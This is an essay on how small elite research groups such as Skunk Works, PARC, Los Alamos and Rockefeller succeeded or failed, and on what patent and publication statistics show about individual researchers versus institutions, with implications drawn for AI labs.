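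Other rules deal with money and contracts. The two sides should agree on the specifications in advance and list the military standards that the contractor will knowingly ignore, to avoid arguments halfway through. The customer should pay on time, so that the contractor does not have to keep borrowing from the bank. The two sides should also trust each other, which keeps correspondence to a minimum. The wording is "mutual trust" in Michigan Tech's copy of the rules and "absolute trust" in the version Sadki quotes from the 1994 memoir by Johnson's successor, Ben Rich.

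Johnson's last rule says that pay should not depend on how many people someone supervises. In most companies, engineers have to become managers to earn a higher salary, and managers then have a reason to hire because supervising more people raises their pay. Zuckerberg was describing the same problem when he complained that managers soon lose their technical skill. Johnson's solution was to pay good engineers well without making them become managers.

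Nobody has built the same aircraft both with and without the rules, so it is hard to say how much the rules helped. *Managing Lockheed's Skunk Works* says that competitors found the method difficult to copy, and quotes Johnson's complaint that "very seldom has the formula been followed". The competitors may have lacked discipline, or the rules may work only with the right customer. Rich's *Clarence Leonard (Kelly) Johnson* describes one successful transfer, a similar operation that Johnson set up for Lockheed's Agena-D satellite. It shows that the method could work for more than aircraft, but still under Johnson and at Lockheed.

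### What stood behind the small team

Lockheed gave Johnson engineers he did not have to find or train. Core Memory describes the U-2 team as a "reconstituted" Skunk Works, which suggests that the company had let the unit shrink when it had less to do. An independent firm of 81 people would have had to recruit its own engineers and pay them between projects. Johnson also needed his employer's permission. In November 1954 Lockheed's managers were so busy with other work that they told him not to commit to anything in Washington. He won them over by telling them an official had said the government was in effect drafting him.

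Johnson also had a single customer, the CIA, with the president behind it. Eisenhower had insisted on an unconventional arrangement to keep the U-2 out of the Defense Department's bureaucracy and rivalries among the armed services. The CIA's director could spend money without vouchers, which meant no competitive bidding and no public accounts, and Lockheed could buy most of its supplies without public bidding too. The agency gave Lockheed performance requirements instead of the Air Force's more rigid technical specifications, and Johnson agreed that this would save a lot of money. In February 1955, nine days before the two sides signed the formal contract, Bissell posted a cheque for $1,256,000 to Johnson's home. Few public agencies could have worked like this, even if they approved of Johnson's rules.

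The government also did much of the supporting work. In April 1955 the CIA planned for 357 people to run and fly the U-2 at its headquarters, a test base and three foreign bases. For the A-12 it built an 8,500-foot runway at a remote test site in Nevada and resurfaced 18 miles of road for the fuel trucks. The Navy provided three surplus hangars and more than 100 houses. The Air Force trained the pilots and later refuelled the aircraft in flight. The counts of 50 or 81 people at Skunk Works therefore cover only part of the staff and are not comparable with the whole staff of another aircraft programme.

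Secrecy kept out visitors, reporters and most auditors, but it sometimes slowed the work. Titanium supply problems ended only in 1961, after officials at Titanium Metals learned what the metal was for and how urgent the project was. Lockheed had to move the finished A-12 to Nevada by road in a covered load 35 feet wide, and crews took down road signs and trimmed trees to make room. When a later delivery hit a Greyhound bus, project managers quickly paid $4,890 for the damage to avoid explaining in court why the load was so wide.

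### Growth and cancellation

As the A-12 gained more equipment, its problems became harder for a few people to manage. By 1965 its wiring was failing under heat and vibration, and CIA officials thought careless maintenance by Lockheed's employees was partly to blame. In August the CIA's John Parangosky raised the project's problems with Johnson, who went to take charge in person. Johnson estimated that a third of the trouble came from "bum engineering", and wrote that adding so many systems had greatly complicated the aircraft. He tightened inspection, held daily talks with his supervisors and increased supervision in the electrical group by 500 percent.

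The project got back on schedule, and the aircraft passed its final tests that November. The small, lightly supervised team had come to need more supervision, and the founder himself had to provide it. Even then, an A-12 crashed just after take-off on 28 December because someone had wired its stability system wrongly, an error that an investigation put down to negligence. The pilot ejected safely.

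Other Skunk Works projects ended early. The Air Force considered buying up to 100 interceptor versions of the A-12, but Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, cancelled the project after Lockheed had built three. Another version carried a drone on its back. In 1966 a failed launch destroyed the carrier aircraft and killed one of its crew, and the Air Force used B-52 bombers to carry the drones instead. Land's committee rejected the CL-400, Lockheed's hydrogen-fuelled design, in September 1958.

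The A-12 flew only 29 missions before President Johnson confirmed its retirement in May 1968. Pedlow and Welzenbach attribute this to budget pressure and competition with the Air Force, which had ordered 31 of a similar aircraft, the SR-71. Lockheed says the SR-71 flew at Mach 3.2 and 100,000 feet. CIA data in 1966 put it at Mach 3.0 and up to 5,000 feet below the A-12, which had reached 90,000 feet in its final tests. Both organizations had a stake in these figures, since Lockheed advertises the SR-71 and the CIA was trying to save its A-12 fleet.

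The A-12 had also lost its original purpose. Rodgers had calculated that a small, very fast aircraft at about 90,000 feet would leave such a faint, brief mark on a radar screen that a human operator would probably miss it. By 1962 the United States knew that the Soviet Union had connected a computer to a new radar and could pick out such marks. After the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960, Eisenhower and Kennedy had also publicly promised not to fly over the Soviet Union. The CIA had ordered the A-12 to photograph Soviet territory, but it never did, and it photographed North Vietnam and North Korea instead.

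### How much carries over to research?

Skunk Works knew from the start what it had to achieve. The U-2 had to carry 450 pounds of equipment above 70,000 feet, and a test flight would show whether it could. Johnson could rule out some bad ideas with arithmetic alone. In 1958 the Navy proposed an inflatable aircraft that a balloon would lift to its starting height, and Johnson calculated that the balloon would have to be a mile wide.

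The A-12 team did research in one sense, because it often did not know how to reach its goal. Between Mach 2.4 and 2.8, the aircraft's own shock wave disturbed the air going into the engines. After long and frustrating experiments, the engineers redesigned the inlet around a movable spike that shifted by up to three feet to hold the shock wave in place. They did not know the solution in advance, but they could tell whether a design worked. Johnson's rules suit that kind of problem, because a quick and clear test replaces reports and committees.

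Johnson's methods suit open-ended research less well than building aircraft. Nobody could have specified Jansky's discovery of radio waves from space in advance. Pencilled drawings and short assembly lines are little help to a researcher who may need years to learn whether a question was worth asking. Johnson's strict limit on the number of people connected with a project would also have excluded people in other groups whose work was needed for the transistor, such as Ohl and the metallurgists.

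AI research includes both kinds of problem. Making a training run faster, or lowering a model's loss for the same amount of computation, resembles the work on the inlet, because a lab can measure the result soon after each attempt. A small team with one manager, few required reports and plenty of computing power should do well at it. Deciding what to measure is closer to the choice Bell left to its researchers and systems engineers. A lab that chooses the wrong measure can meet its target and still produce something of little use, as happened with the A-12.

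## What do other small research groups show, including the failures?

In 1970 Xerox, the photocopier company, opened a research centre in Palo Alto, California, known as PARC. Its work was very useful, but other companies got most of the benefit. PARC appears on almost every list of great research groups, usually close to Bell Labs and Skunk Works. These lists seldom include groups that had similar people and money but produced little, which makes it hard to tell why the famous ones succeeded.

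### PARC and the Laboratory of Molecular Biology

PARC owes most of its fame to its Computer Science Laboratory, where a few dozen researchers worked under Bob Taylor. Taylor had no research record, but he had funded computer science at ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and he knew who the best young people were. He thought one great person could do what ten good people could not. Applicants gave a talk to the whole laboratory and answered hard questions, and Taylor hired only those whom nearly everybody wanted. The researchers all reported directly to him and chose their own projects. Their only compulsory meeting was weekly. A researcher or guest had 45 minutes to use as they liked, and the audience felt free to shout at them.

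Xerox funded PARC generously. PARC's managers asked for at least five years without pressure to produce anything to sell, and wanted Xerox to judge them only after ten. When Xerox would not let the laboratory buy a PDP-10, a competitor's computer, the researchers built a copy. By 1973 they had the Alto, a personal computer with a graphical screen and a mouse. They linked the machines with a network called Ethernet and wrote a word processor, Bravo, that showed a document as it would look on paper. Much of this drew on earlier ideas. Alan Kay, who led a neighbouring group, said that the researchers belonged to the first generation to grow up with this kind of computing, and that ARPA, not Xerox, had paid for their PhDs.

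Xerox succeeded with PARC's laser printer but not with its computers. It did not sell an office computer based on the Alto until 1981, and the machine was too expensive for most offices. Apple and Microsoft turned the ideas into mass-market products. Charles Simonyi, who co-wrote Bravo, moved to Microsoft and led the work on Word. PARC's researchers were arrogant towards the rest of the company, where few people understood computing. Taylor managed his own staff well but dealt badly with Xerox's management. Bell Labs had systems engineers who took its findings to Western Electric, but Xerox had nobody in that job.

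The Medical Research Council, which funds medical research for the British government, did not need to sell anything. In 1947 it set up the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England, as a small unit in the university's physics department. The laboratory's leaders, Max Perutz and John Kendrew, wanted to use X-rays to work out the structure of proteins. Perutz had started on haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, in 1937, and did not have its structure until 1959.

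The unit recruited informally. Francis Crick joined in 1949, aged 33 and without a doctorate, after spending the war designing naval mines. A laboratory that ranked applicants by their records would probably have turned him down. James Watson arrived two years later, aged 23. In 1953 the two men worked out the double helix structure of DNA, relying on X-ray results that Rosalind Franklin and Maurice Wilkins had obtained at another laboratory, at King's College London.

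In 1962 the council gave the group its own building and brought in Frederick Sanger, who had already won a Nobel Prize. It funded the laboratory as a whole, which spared group leaders most of the work of applying for grants. They kept their groups small, shared expensive instruments and had workshops that could build new ones. Perutz wrote that creativity could not be organised, though a good laboratory could foster it and paperwork could kill it. The laboratory counts 12 Nobel Prizes, shared by 16 of its scientists, but this includes Sanger's 1958 prize for work he did before he joined.

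Drug companies turned much of the research into products. In 1975 Georges Köhler and César Milstein found a way to make unlimited amounts of a single chosen antibody. Nobody in the British government patented the method, and companies built a large industry on it. Gregory Winter's later work on human antibodies led, through a spin-off company, to Humira, for years the world's best-selling drug. A public funder can count it as a success when others profit from its research. PARC also did very well by that standard, and the laser printer alone probably earned back what Xerox had spent on PARC.

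### Los Alamos and the other 97 percent

The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the first atomic bombs between 1943 and 1945. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, worked hard to recruit the best physicists he could find, and his staff and consultants included several past and future Nobel laureates. He first estimated that the job would take about 50 scientists and 50 technicians. By 1945 more than 3,500 people worked there, in a hierarchy that hurt the pride of some of them.

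Los Alamos was still a small part of the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Most of them built or ran the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, which produced the uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos accounted for less than 3 percent of the workforce and about 4 percent of the cost, or $74 million out of $1.9 billion.

The physicists needed the plants' output even to learn whether their designs would work. They had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In 1944, when they tested plutonium from the reactor at Oak Ridge, they found that such a bomb would start its chain reaction too early and fizzle. That August, Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around a harder design, which used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. The new design needed many more people, including explosives experts. General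 Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project, got him the people and the equipment.

Los Alamos supports the idea that a few exceptional people can solve the decisive problem, but those people could not have made any plutonium by themselves. AI research depends on computing power in a similar way.

The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, with the help of designs from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and spied for Moscow.

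### Fifth Generation and Interval Research

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation computer project in 1982 to build machines that could reason with stored knowledge, using many processors at once. The central institute in Tokyo began with about 40 researchers on loan from computer companies and national laboratories. Its research director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, picked them himself and wanted nobody over 35. The ministry spent more than 50 billion yen, or about $400 million, over a decade, and the computer companies built the experimental machines.

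By 1992 the project had produced working parallel computers, the software to run them and well-trained researchers, but nothing that many people wanted to buy. Fuchi had committed the institute at the start to logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. The institute designed special hardware to do this quickly, but ordinary processors improved so fast in the meantime that standard workstations could run much of the same software at a lower price. The companies saw no market for the machines, and their researchers went back to other work.

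The institute's staff were probably as good as its sponsors hoped, but selecting able people did not protect Fuchi from giving them the wrong plan. A ten-year national programme was hard to change, and the choice of hardware made it harder.

Interval Research came as close as any group to repeating PARC. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and David Liddle, who had led the development of Xerox's office computer, founded it in Palo Alto in 1992. Allen promised about $100 million over ten years. They hired roughly a hundred people, including PARC veterans, artists and social scientists, to invent future technology for media and home computing. The laboratory produced patents, prototypes and a few small companies. One of these companies, Purple Moon, made computer games for girls and closed in 1999. Allen shut the laboratory in 2000, and in 2010 a company he owned used some of the laboratory's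 patents to sue Apple, Google and others.

Taylor's group had worked towards one goal, the office of the future, and used its own machines every day. Interval had no comparable goal and no parent company with products to improve. The timing was also bad, because in the 1990s an engineer with a good idea for the web could raise money and start a company, and so had less reason to stay in a laboratory. Interval may also have run out of time. If the Medical Research Council had closed Perutz and Kendrew's unit after eight years, in 1955, the unit would have discovered the double helix but no protein structures.

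### Ten successes out of how many?

A 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do good effectively, compared seven cases to find what makes research teams "disruptive", meaning that they changed a field or society out of proportion to their size. Four were Bell Labs, Skunk Works, PARC and Los Alamos. The others were the RAND Corporation, which shaped American nuclear strategy; the Santa Fe Institute, which pioneered the study of complex systems; and the partnership of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The post drew on histories of these groups and two academic reviews of what makes teams productive.

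Its main conclusions were that such teams have excellent researchers, a clear vision and a great deal of autonomy. All seven had a vision. In one of the reviews, Hülseger, Anderson and Salgado's meta-analysis of 104 studies, vision had the strongest correlation with innovation of the 15 factors considered, at 0.49, compared with only 0.17 for team size. Squaring these correlations suggests that vision would account for about 24 percent of the differences in innovation between teams, and size for about 3 percent. But most of the ratings came from team members, and people whose project is going well are likely to think it has a clear vision.

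Autonomy was less common. Researchers at PARC and Santa Fe organised themselves, while Skunk Works and Los Alamos had bosses and fixed teams. The study suggests that hierarchy suits engineering projects with a concrete goal, which fits Johnson's success with the U-2. Not every famous laboratory selected its staff strictly, either. Gilliam (2024), in *Lessons from history’s greatest R&D labs*, points out that Thomas Edison did not search widely for the best researchers, and that many of his employees had no scientific background. Edison had more ideas than he could test himself, so he needed people to help test them.

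The study's author guessed that the best teams have fewer than 15 people, few enough to know one another well and disagree openly, but would not have been very surprised if the best size were around 100. The seven cases can't settle the question, since they range from two people to organisations of more than 3,000. The guess is based more on a statistical finding that small groups of co-authors write more disruptive papers.

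The study's author acknowledges that it had no control group, which makes it hard to say which factors caused success. He found the cases partly by asking people which groups had been influential, and dropped others because too little was known about how they worked. Interval Research and Fuchi's Fifth Generation institute would have had little chance of being included. Yet the institute had a small staff, strong recruits, long-term funding and an exciting vision, and Interval's researchers had plenty of freedom.

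This error is called selection on success. Suppose ten small elite groups are famous for changing their fields. Their success rate is 50 percent if only 20 such groups ever existed, but 2 percent if there were 500. The ten famous stories would be the same in both cases. If large institutions succeed 10 percent of the time, the small groups succeeded five times as often in the first case and one-fifth as often in the second.

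The same problem affects any trait the successful groups have in common. Suppose all ten successful groups had a clear vision and 490 other groups failed. If 480 of the failures also had a clear vision, then 10 of the 490 groups with one succeeded. That is the same 2 percent as before, so a funder learns almost nothing from knowing that a group has a clear vision. If only 40 of the failures had one, the rate is 10 out of 50, or 20 percent. You can't tell which case is true by studying only the ten successful groups.

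Small groups can be a good investment even if few of them succeed. With invented prices of $10 million for a small group and $1 billion for a large institution, 500 small groups with a 2 percent success rate would cost $5 billion and produce ten successes, at $500 million each. A hundred large institutions with a 10 percent success rate would cost $100 billion for the same ten successes, or $10 billion each. A government or foundation that can fund hundreds of groups might therefore do very well with small ones. A company that builds a single elite laboratory has a 98 percent chance of failure, with no other groups to make up for it.

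More careful research can have the same weakness. Heinze, Shapira and colleagues (2009), in *Organizational and institutional influences on creativity in scientific research*, asked 185 experts to name outstanding work in nanotechnology and human genetics, and looked at who had won prizes. They then studied 20 of the most highly rated groups through 44 interviews. At the time of their main discovery, the groups typically had six to eight researchers, including students, and sometimes only two or three. The researchers judged small size to be highly influential in 15 of the cases. But all 20 cases were successes, and if most groups in these fields have six to eight members, one would expect the creative groups to be that size too.

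Heinze and colleagues tell us more about the groups' surroundings. Most worked inside large, well-equipped organisations with experts in many neighbouring fields, where they could test a risky idea quickly and drop it if it failed. Money that leaders could spend freely was highly important in eight cases and had some influence in seven more. Several groups grew a lot after their discovery to follow it up, so a famous laboratory's group may be much larger ten years later than it was when it made the discovery.

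Studying people who narrowly missed a discovery is another way to avoid the error. Able biologists missed RNA interference, a process by which cells silence genes, several times before others discovered it, partly because they did not recognise the opportunity. Anyone who studied only the discoverers would give too much credit to qualities that the biologists who missed it also had.

### Rogers Hollingsworth's comparison

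J. Rogers Hollingsworth, a historian at the University of Wisconsin, spent more than a decade comparing research organisations, including less successful ones. He and his colleagues studied about 200 in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. Hollingsworth (2002), in *Research organizations and major discoveries in twentieth-century science*, defines a major discovery in biomedicine as one that gives scientists in several fields a new way of thinking about a problem. He identifies them mainly by prizes such as the Nobel and the Lasker. To reduce the influence of any one committee, he adds work that came close to a Nobel Prize before 1940.

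Hollingsworth and Hollingsworth explain in *Radikale Innovationen und Forschungsorganisation* that the American part of the project covers 128 organisations. Of these, 28 had two or more major discoveries, and the other 100 had one or none and served as the comparison group. Many of these 100 had excellent reputations, published a great deal and employed members of the National Academy of Sciences.

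Very large organisations rarely made major discoveries, which Hollingsworth blames on problems that usually come with size. Large organisations split into many departments, which hire narrow specialists. They also control budgets and research programmes more centrally, and may cover so many fields that people can no longer talk to one another. The organisations that made repeated discoveries had a moderate range of fields, constant contact between them, and leaders who could see where science was heading. On this account, a small institute with only one kind of expert would do badly because it would have no different fields to combine.

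Size alone does not explain the results, since the six organisations with the most discoveries include parts of some large universities. The six are the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Cambridge, the California Institute of Technology, Harvard's College of Arts and Sciences, the Johns Hopkins medical school and Rockefeller University in New York. Rockefeller was small but came first, with more major biomedical discoveries than all of Germany's Kaiser Wilhelm and Max Planck Institutes combined.

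The Rockefeller Institute, funded by the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, opened without students or departments. Its first director, Simon Flexner, could not hire the most eminent people, because senior American professors would not risk their secure posts. He recruited scientists from Europe and Japan instead, many of whom had changed fields. Several were Jewish, at a time of strong anti-Semitism, so Flexner may have found talent that others refused to consider. Selection later became very strict. According to a former president, an unwritten rule for most of the institute's history was to give permanent posts only to people who seemed capable of winning a Nobel Prize.

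Money alone was not enough. Hollingsworth and Hollingsworth mention three other well-endowed institutions from about the same time: the Phipps Institute in Philadelphia, the Memorial Institute for Infectious Diseases in Chicago and the Carnegie Institution in Washington. None matched Rockefeller. Rockefeller itself began to lose its dominance in the 1950s. It grew, its scientists stopped eating lunch together, and fewer of them went to the weekly lectures. Growth was probably only part of the cause, because jet travel also made the West Coast more attractive and federal grants gave rivals the money that once only Rockefeller had.

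The University of Chicago fits the theory poorly. It put all its biomedical sciences in one division under a single head, which should have helped, but it made very few discoveries of this kind. Hollingsworth and Hollingsworth attribute this to its biologists being slow to take up the type of genetics that came to dominate the field. Like Fuchi's institute, Chicago had a suitable organisation but backed the wrong research. The explanation is plausible, but it means that the right structure can't guarantee discoveries without good research taste.

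The comparison's design also has limits. The researchers chose organisations by their results and then looked back for differences, which is a good way to find traits that go with success. But they also decided how many unsuccessful organisations to include, so 28 out of 128 is not a success rate and can't give the odds for a new small institute. Many of the traits also depend on judgement, and a historian who knows that a laboratory won several Nobel Prizes may be more likely to see its director as a visionary.

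Hollingsworth has argued for building more small institutes. The Santa Fe Institute's *Hollingsworth and co-authors recommend major investment* reports that he and his co-authors took Rockefeller, the Salk Institute in California and Santa Fe itself as their models, because those institutes produced so many breakthroughs for their size. Three successful institutes can't show how often such places fail, and Santa Fe has an interest in the recommendation.

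The University of California at Berkeley is a better test, because Hollingsworth and Hollingsworth made a prediction about it. Berkeley had scattered its biologists over many departments, and for more than 60 years none of its work in biology counted as a major discovery. The geneticist Curt Stern belonged to the zoology department, and whenever he wanted to teach genetics he met objections from the genetics department, in the College of Agriculture, which considered the subject its own. Around 1990 the university abolished more than a dozen departments and reorganised biology, and Hollingsworth and Hollingsworth expected major discoveries to follow.

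After the reform, James Allison's work at Berkeley in the 1990s led to a new kind of cancer treatment, and Jennifer Doudna helped turn CRISPR into a tool for editing genes in 2012. Both later won Nobel Prizes. But Randy Schekman also won one, in 2013, for research on how cells transport proteins that he had begun at Berkeley in the 1970s, under the old structure. Prizes can come decades after the work, so Berkeley's record before the reform was better than it looked in 2000.

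## How much of research output depends on the person rather than the institution?

Hollingsworth's comparison cannot show whether Rockefeller made its scientists productive or hired people who would have done well anywhere. Telling the two apart requires measuring each researcher's output and tracking whether it changes when researchers change employers or suddenly lose colleagues. Economists have done this, mostly with American patents and academic papers.

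### How uneven is research output?

In 1926 the American statistician Alfred Lotka published a count of how many papers individual scientists had written. *Lotka's law* (Black, 2004) puts the number of authors with *n* papers at about 1/*n*^*a* of the number with one paper, where *a* is often close to 2. If *a* is exactly 2, then for every hundred authors with one paper there are 25 with two and one with ten.

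Under Lotka's law, the number of authors with n papers is proportional to 1/n². The fractions 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on add up to about 1.64, so about 61 percent of authors have written only one paper. A group of 100 researchers would have 61 with one paper, 15 with two, seven with three, four with four and two with five. The other ten or so would have six or more each, and together they would have written about half of the group's papers. In a field of 10,000, about 6,080 people would have one paper and about 640 would have ten or more.

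Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, proposed that in a field with N authors, √N of them write half the papers. Under Price's law, 10 people write half the papers in a group of 100, and 100 people write half the papers in a field of 10,000. The share of people who write half the papers therefore falls from 10 percent to 1 percent.

Lotka's formula gives almost the same answers as Price's only if there is no limit on how many papers one person can write. In the field of 10,000, the most productive author would then have about 6,000 papers, which nobody could manage. If nobody writes more than 200, about 550 people produce half the papers under Lotka's formula, instead of 100.

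Price's law also has a logical problem. It cannot hold for both a field and its parts, as the blog post *Price's law is not intensive* (2021) explains. Suppose a field of 10,000 people consists of 100 identical groups of 100. If ten people in each group write half of that group's papers, then 1,000 people write half of the field's papers, but the law applied to the whole field predicts 100. A company with 10,000 researchers would likewise get very different answers by applying the law to its whole staff and to each department.

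Neither law has a strong record with real data. *Price distribution. An exact formulation of Price's "square root law"* found no empirical support for using Price's law to model publication. Lotka's law often fits better, but Bensman and Smolinsky (2017), in *Lotka's inverse square law of scientific productivity*, found that Lotka had excluded the most productive authors from his data to get his result. His exponent of 2 is therefore least informative about the people elite laboratories most want to hire.

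Research output is uneven. In one large sample of American inventors, the average inventor filed 0.9 successful patents a year, but more than half filed none in a typical year. Counts like these don't show why some people produce more. A professor whose name goes on every paper from a laboratory of 30 people will be near the top of any list, and so will someone with a lot of money or an unusually easy problem.

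### Following inventors from one company to another

Economists separate a person's contribution from the employer's by following people who change jobs. *Human Capital, Firm Capabilities, and Innovation* (Bhaskarabhatla, Hegde and Peeters, 2017) illustrates the method with three inventors and two companies. Inventor A has two patents at company X. Inventor C has three at company Y. Inventor B gets four patents at X, then moves to Y and gets six there. B's move suggests that working at Y is worth two extra patents. Without those two, C would have one patent to A's two, so A is the better inventor although C has more patents.

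With real data, the economists estimate all the effects at once, using an equation of this form:

output = inventor effect + company effect + other measured influences + error

A method that John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis developed in 1999 to study wages in France can separate the effect of an inventor from the effect of a company. The inventor effect stays with a person through every job, and the company effect is the same for everyone who works there. People who change jobs connect the companies, so the method can also rate inventors who never move, provided that somebody else has moved to or from their company.

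*Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?* (Bhaskarabhatla, Cabral and colleagues, 2021) covers 37 years of US patents and finds that inventors' human capital, meaning whatever they carry from job to job, explains 5 to 10 times as much of the variance in their output as their companies' capabilities do. The sample included over 700,000 inventors at 2,500 listed companies, according to NYU Stern's *Why Are Workers at Some Companies More Innovative Than Others?* (2020).

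In the 2017 version, inventor effects explained 23 to 29 percent of the variance in patenting, and company effects 3 to 5 percent. Inventors explained nearly 17 times as much as companies in computing and information technology, but about six times as much in chemicals, drugs and medical instruments, probably because inventors in the latter fields depend more on their employers' laboratories and equipment. AI belongs to computing, but researchers who need thousands of expensive chips may be closer to chemists than to most programmers in how much they depend on their employers.

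Liu, Mao and Tian (2023), in *The role of human capital*, used the same method on 204,678 inventors at 5,722 companies between 1970 and 2003. They also classified patents by whether they drew on existing knowledge, defined by the patents and citations of the previous five years. A patent was exploratory if at least 60 percent of its citations fell outside that knowledge, and exploitative if at least 60 percent fell inside it. The table gives the share of variance in each measure that inventors and companies explain.

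| Measure | Inventors | Companies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patents | 28.4% | 4.5% | 6.3 |
| Citations per patent | 26.6% | 3.1% | 8.6 |
| Share of exploitative patents | 33.3% | 23.1% | 1.4 |
| Share of exploratory patents | 31.8% | 24.0% | 1.3 |

How much inventors produce, and how often others cite their work, depends much more on the inventors than on their employers. But the employer has almost as much influence as the inventor on whether the work breaks new ground. That fits what happened at Bell Labs after 1984, when many researchers stayed but their research moved closer to the company's immediate needs.

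Liu and colleagues also studied five US states whose courts made it harder for employees who knew trade secrets to join a competitor. Afterwards, companies had more influence than inventors over the kind of work inventors did. Researchers who can easily leave have more say over what they study, so a lab that wants to set its own direction may find famous researchers harder to direct than less mobile ones.

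### What a share of variance means

Shares of variance measure how far differences between people or companies explain differences in output, not how much credit each deserves for an invention. If every company gave its inventors identical laboratories, the company's share would be zero, even though nobody could do much without a laboratory. Both studies cover listed American companies, which usually have the money, lawyers and equipment to support an inventor. They show that moving between such companies changes an inventor's output fairly little, but not what would happen if the same person worked alone.

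Comparing variances also exaggerates the gap, because variance squares the differences. If inventors explain 6.3 times as much variance as companies, the typical difference between inventors is about 2.5 times the typical difference between companies. On these figures, a company with 1,000 inventors that rose from average to one standard deviation above average would gain about as much as if it replaced 400 average inventors with people one standard deviation better. Which option is better depends on what each costs. The researchers, quoted by NYU Stern, similarly leave open whether a company does better by building its capabilities or by hiring top inventors.

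In the 2017 model, inventors, companies and other measured influences together explained less than half of the variance in patenting. The rest comes from things that change from year to year, such as luck, timing and the choice of project. Past output still helps predict later output. A 1 percent increase in an inventor's average past output was associated with a 0.43 to 0.76 percent increase in a later year, or 0.27 to 0.53 percent after the economists allowed for differences between companies. But an employer who hires someone after an outstanding run should expect some of that performance not to last.

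The answer also depends on whose output is being explained. *Decomposing the Drivers of Innovation Performance* (2026) uses 43 years of US patents to examine why some companies' divisions innovate more than others. Averaged over four measures, the business unit explains 32.6 percent of the variance, star inventors 11.5 percent and the parent corporation 5.5 percent. According to *Unlocking the power of innovation*, from the Journal of Management Studies, the parent's share is highest for financial value, at 12.4 percent, and only 1 percent for the number of patents.

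These results are consistent with the inventor studies, because a division's effect includes its managers, equipment and history, as well as all its inventors who are not stars. But the results weaken the idea that a few stars account for most of an organisation's success. Skunk Works was a unit of this kind inside Lockheed, and Bell's solid-state group was a smaller one inside Bell Labs. The statistics support the view that the immediate group matters much more than the company around it, but they don't show how much of that comes from the group's size, its members or how its leader ran it.

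### Where talented inventors go

Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues found that talented inventors tend to join companies with weak invention capabilities but talented colleagues. They estimated inventor and company effects from the ten years before each move, so that an inventor's later success could not influence the estimates. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in their own data.

The economists' explanation is that inventors care about both pay and inventing. People who already invent a lot get less satisfaction from inventing even more, so they prefer a company that pays better to one that would help them invent. Weaker inventors will accept less pay to work where the help is good. Meta's large pay offers in 2025 to researchers at stronger labs seem to fit this pattern.

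Measurement error may explain part of this pattern. In the example of the three inventors, suppose two of B's six patents at company Y were due to luck. The method would then overrate Y and underrate C, who works there, by two patents each. Such random errors make good inventors seem to work at weak companies, even if they don't. The errors are largest where few people move, and only 16 percent of Liu and colleagues' inventors ever changed employer. Using only the years before a move probably reduces the problem without removing it.

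The preference for talented colleagues is easier to believe, since it appears in both studies and has plausible causes. Able people may learn from one another or enjoy working together, and either would help a lab that already has a high proportion of talented people recruit more. Taylor's practice at PARC of hiring only people whom nearly everyone wanted would have helped recruitment in the same way.

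Some companies also hire good inventors and then waste them. Guccione and Roldan-Blanco (2026), in *Economic Growth when Knowledge is Concentrated*, analysed US patents from 1976 to 2018 and again found that inventors matter far more than companies. Inventor effects accounted for 85 percent of the variance their model explained, and company effects for 8 percent. The most productive inventors were more likely to work in industries with strong competition. In the paper's theoretical model, a dominant company hires talented inventors partly to keep them from competitors, and then has little reason to use their ideas. Guccione and Roldan-Blanco estimate that the economy loses about a third of its potential growth because inventors are hard to match with the companies that would use them best. That estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions, though Xerox's handling of PARC's computers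 shows that such waste can happen.

### When scientists disappear

People choose to change jobs, which weakens any conclusion from comparing their output before and after. An inventor may move because a breakthrough is already close, or because an employer has noticed a decline. Liu and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing moves between similar companies with moves between very different ones, and found that inventors mattered much more than companies in both cases. Better evidence comes from events that the people being studied did not choose.

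From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities. Some departments lost many people and others none, for reasons unrelated to how well their research was going. Allied bombing later destroyed some university buildings and spared others. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used both events to compare the effects of losing people with those of losing buildings and equipment. A department that lost 10 percent of its human capital produced 0.2 standard deviations less research in the short run, and the loss persisted. Losing 10 percent of its physical capital reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered.

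In the short run, losing people did four times as much damage as losing an equal share of buildings, and the damage was much harder to repair. Losing star scientists was especially harmful. A university with enough money can rebuild a laboratory, but a department that has lost its leading scientists may struggle to attract others as good. Many of those dismissed did outstanding work elsewhere. Hans Bethe, who lost his post at Tübingen in 1933, led the theoretical division at Los Alamos ten years later.

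Waldinger's result doesn't transfer easily to a modern AI lab. A physicist in the 1930s could do important work with fairly cheap equipment, and a theorist needed almost none. Research has since come to rely on much more expensive equipment, such as particle accelerators, and losing 10 percent of its computers might hurt an AI lab more than losing 10 percent of its rooms hurt a German chemistry department. The dismissals also removed teachers, colleagues and referees all at once, so part of the damage was to the department as an institution.

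The sudden death of a leading scientist gives another way to measure one person's contribution. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied 112 academic stars who died early and unexpectedly. Their collaborators' quality-adjusted publication output then fell by 5 to 8 percent on average and did not recover. At that rate, the death of a star with 40 collaborators would remove the equivalent of two or three collaborators' work, as well as the star's own.

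MIT News reports that a star's death did not affect projects already under way, and that collaborators' output began to decline only several years later. The loss depended more on whether a collaborator worked on similar ideas than on whether they were physically or socially close to the star. If stars had mostly helped with the daily work, the decline should have started at once. Instead, colleagues could finish what the star had planned, but then had to choose new problems themselves. The delay and the link to similar ideas are good evidence that leading researchers supply ideas and a sense of which problems are worth studying, which is close to what AI researchers call taste.

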